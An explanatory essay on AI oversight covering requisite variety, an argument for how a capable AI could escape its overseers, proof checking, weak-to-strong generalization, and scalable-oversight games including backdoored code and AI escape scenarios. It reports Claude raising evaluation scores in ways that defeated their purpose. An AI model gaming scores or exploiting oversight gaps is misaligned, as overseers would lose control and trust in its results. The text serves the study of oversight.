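Norman and Bar-Yam illustrate requisite variety with a system that faces four kinds of disturbance and has responses to only three. They say a system with too little variety will fail sooner or later. How soon depends on what causes the disturbances. If the fourth kind arrives at random, on one day in a thousand, the system lasts almost three years on average, but an opponent who knows about the gap can use it on the first day.

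This leads to a much better argument that a capable AI could escape its overseers:

1. The overseers have no adequate response to at least one thing the AI could do.
2. The AI can find it.
3. The AI has a goal that doing it would serve.
4. The overseers won't find and close the gap first, or recover afterwards.

None of these premises is about whether an AI has more states than its overseers. Suppose an office has 1,000 doors, one of which is unlocked at night. A guard who can patrol them in a thousand different orders has far more options than a burglar with one plan, but the burglar gets in if that plan is to use the unlocked door. An AI with fewer states than its overseers could evade their oversight in the same way.

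The second and third premises are about capability and goals. An AI with a harmful goal that can't identify the gap in oversight can exploit it only by luck, and an AI that knows about the gap but has no use for it may never exploit it. For example, an overseer who catches 90% of harmful outputs fails completely only against an AI that can identify the other 10%.

Ashby noted that his outcome table is identical to the pay-off matrix of game theory, the mathematics of players with different goals. A predator's attack, for example, is a series of moves, and the prey has to answer each one. Ashby also noted that his earlier chapters had not explicitly considered regulators that compete with each other.

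An opponent may also do something that isn't in the overseers' table. Someone who has carefully compared locks may not have thought of a burglar who unscrews the hinges. Chin and colleagues warn that designers may not know all the disturbances in advance. A calculation of requisite variety can't account for possibilities that people left out of the set.

Greater capability does not help against an overseer who has a winning reply to every possible move. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then adding five minus whatever the opponent just added, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. This rule needs only four entries, one for each number the opponent can add, and it beats any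 opponent, however intelligent. The models' results stopped improving with general capability once they had found the best strategy.

Most situations are more complicated than this game and have no list of all possible moves. Overseers can sometimes simplify them, for example by limiting what the AI can do or which tools it can use. They can also learn from failed attempts if the damage is small enough to repair. Neither helps if the AI uses a route they didn't consider and its first success is a disaster.

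### Checking and producing

Overseers may be able to check an AI's answer even if they couldn't have found it themselves. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check the result in an afternoon.

Proof checkers can verify mathematical proofs that no person could follow. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker only has to confirm each step, so a fairly small program can verify a proof with millions of steps. It doesn't need any information about how the proof was found or why the idea behind it works.

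Proof checking is an effective reply to the argument from superior selection. If the checker is correct, even a more capable AI cannot get a false proof past it, because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. The AI could look for a bug in the checker instead, but the checker is a small program, which people can examine much more thoroughly than a large neural network.

However, the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the exact statement somebody wrote down. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

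Two short conditions are enough to specify sorting. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for good medical advice or a fair economic policy, and a list of forbidden actions may leave out something harmful. Proof checking can therefore let people oversee systems far more capable than they are, but only on the parts of a task they can state precisely. For the rest, they have to rely on their own judgment, which may be worse than the AI's.

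### Training a model that is better than its teacher

Researchers have used a small model in place of human judges to study what happens when the judge is less capable than the model it judges. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues trained a model at the level of GPT-4 using only the answers of a model at the level of GPT-2. The strong model recovered a substantial part of the difference between its teacher's performance and what it could have achieved with correct answers, rather than simply copying the teacher's mistakes.

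The usual measure of this is the performance gap recovered. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) writes it as

PGR = (R_T − R_T2S) / (R_T − R_S),

where R_T is the error of the weak teacher, R_T2S that of the strong student after learning from the teacher, and R_S that of the strong model after learning from correct answers. If these errors are 40%, 25% and 10%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, and the PGR is 0.5. At 0 the student is no better than its teacher, and at 1 it is as good as if the teacher had made no mistakes.

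A strong student model can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot. Suppose the task is to recognise favourable film reviews, and the student has already learned 1,000 distinctions that the teacher's labels might be about. Picking one of them takes about 10 bits of information. A yes-or-no label that is wrong at random a fifth of the time carries up to 0.28 bits, so about 36 labels could in principle be enough. After that, the student can rely on its own knowledge of the distinction and ignore the teacher's errors.

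Experiments support the idea that earlier learning matters. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different stages of pretraining, and found that the ability to surpass a weak teacher emerges fairly abruptly during pretraining. The paper also proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the teacher's bias. For example, if the teacher always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the student may learn to do the same.

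More supervision does not always help either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large experiments in which adding examples labelled by the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. An overseer who corrects an AI very often but makes consistent mistakes could therefore make the AI worse.

AI systems have also worked on improving these methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on four promising techniques and reached a PGR of 0.23. The student had about 4 billion parameters and the teacher about half a billion. Copies of Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 total hours of work, which cost about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

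Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes raised the score in unexpected ways that defeated the score's purpose. It concluded that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in this kind of research, replacing having and testing ideas. As with Ashby's mechanical chess player, somebody still has to supply a criterion that rewards the right ideas.

Calculating a PGR also requires the correct answers, which the researchers have because they chose tasks that people can already do. Overseers of a model that knows more than any person could not calculate a PGR, so they might not notice that their training had stopped working.

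### Judging a stronger opponent

In training experiments the strong model has no reason to resist its teacher. Engels and colleagues looked at the harder case in which it tries to win. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent, and rated the models as chess players are rated. If the opponent's rating is higher than the overseer's by g points, the overseer wins with probability

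p = 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and one time in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Each model had one rating for general capability and separate ratings for how well it played overseer and opponent in each game. This let the researchers measure how much general capability helped in each role.

They used the results to estimate how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. These are the estimated chances of success when the strongest model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's:

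| Game | What the overseer does | Whom greater capability helps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer in a group | Both, but the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden fault in a program | Mainly the opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | The overseer | 9.4% |

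The same difference in general capability gives very different results across the four settings, so there is no single gap at which oversight fails. Oversight works best in Debate because a more capable judge makes better decisions, while more capable debaters gain almost nothing, since they argue against each other. In Wargames, too, only the overseer benefits from capability, but the success rate is the lowest of the four, apparently because the AI trying to escape starts with a large advantage.

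The starting advantage also determines whether intermediate overseers help. Every step of nested oversight has to succeed. Suppose each point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both sides. With no starting advantage, a single step across a gap of 400 succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 both succeed only 6% of the time. If the overseer has a starting advantage of 300 points in each game, the chance of success is 36% with one step, 41% with two, and 38% with three. Breaking up a large gap therefore helps only if the overseer is likely to win each of the smaller contests.

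The estimates fall further for stronger systems, but they come from games that leave out much of real oversight. The debaters argued against each other as instructed and did not work together to fool the judge. The AI in Wargames only had to describe an escape, which is easier than carrying one out. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, because the code only had to pass automated tests and give a wrong answer on one chosen input. Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models.
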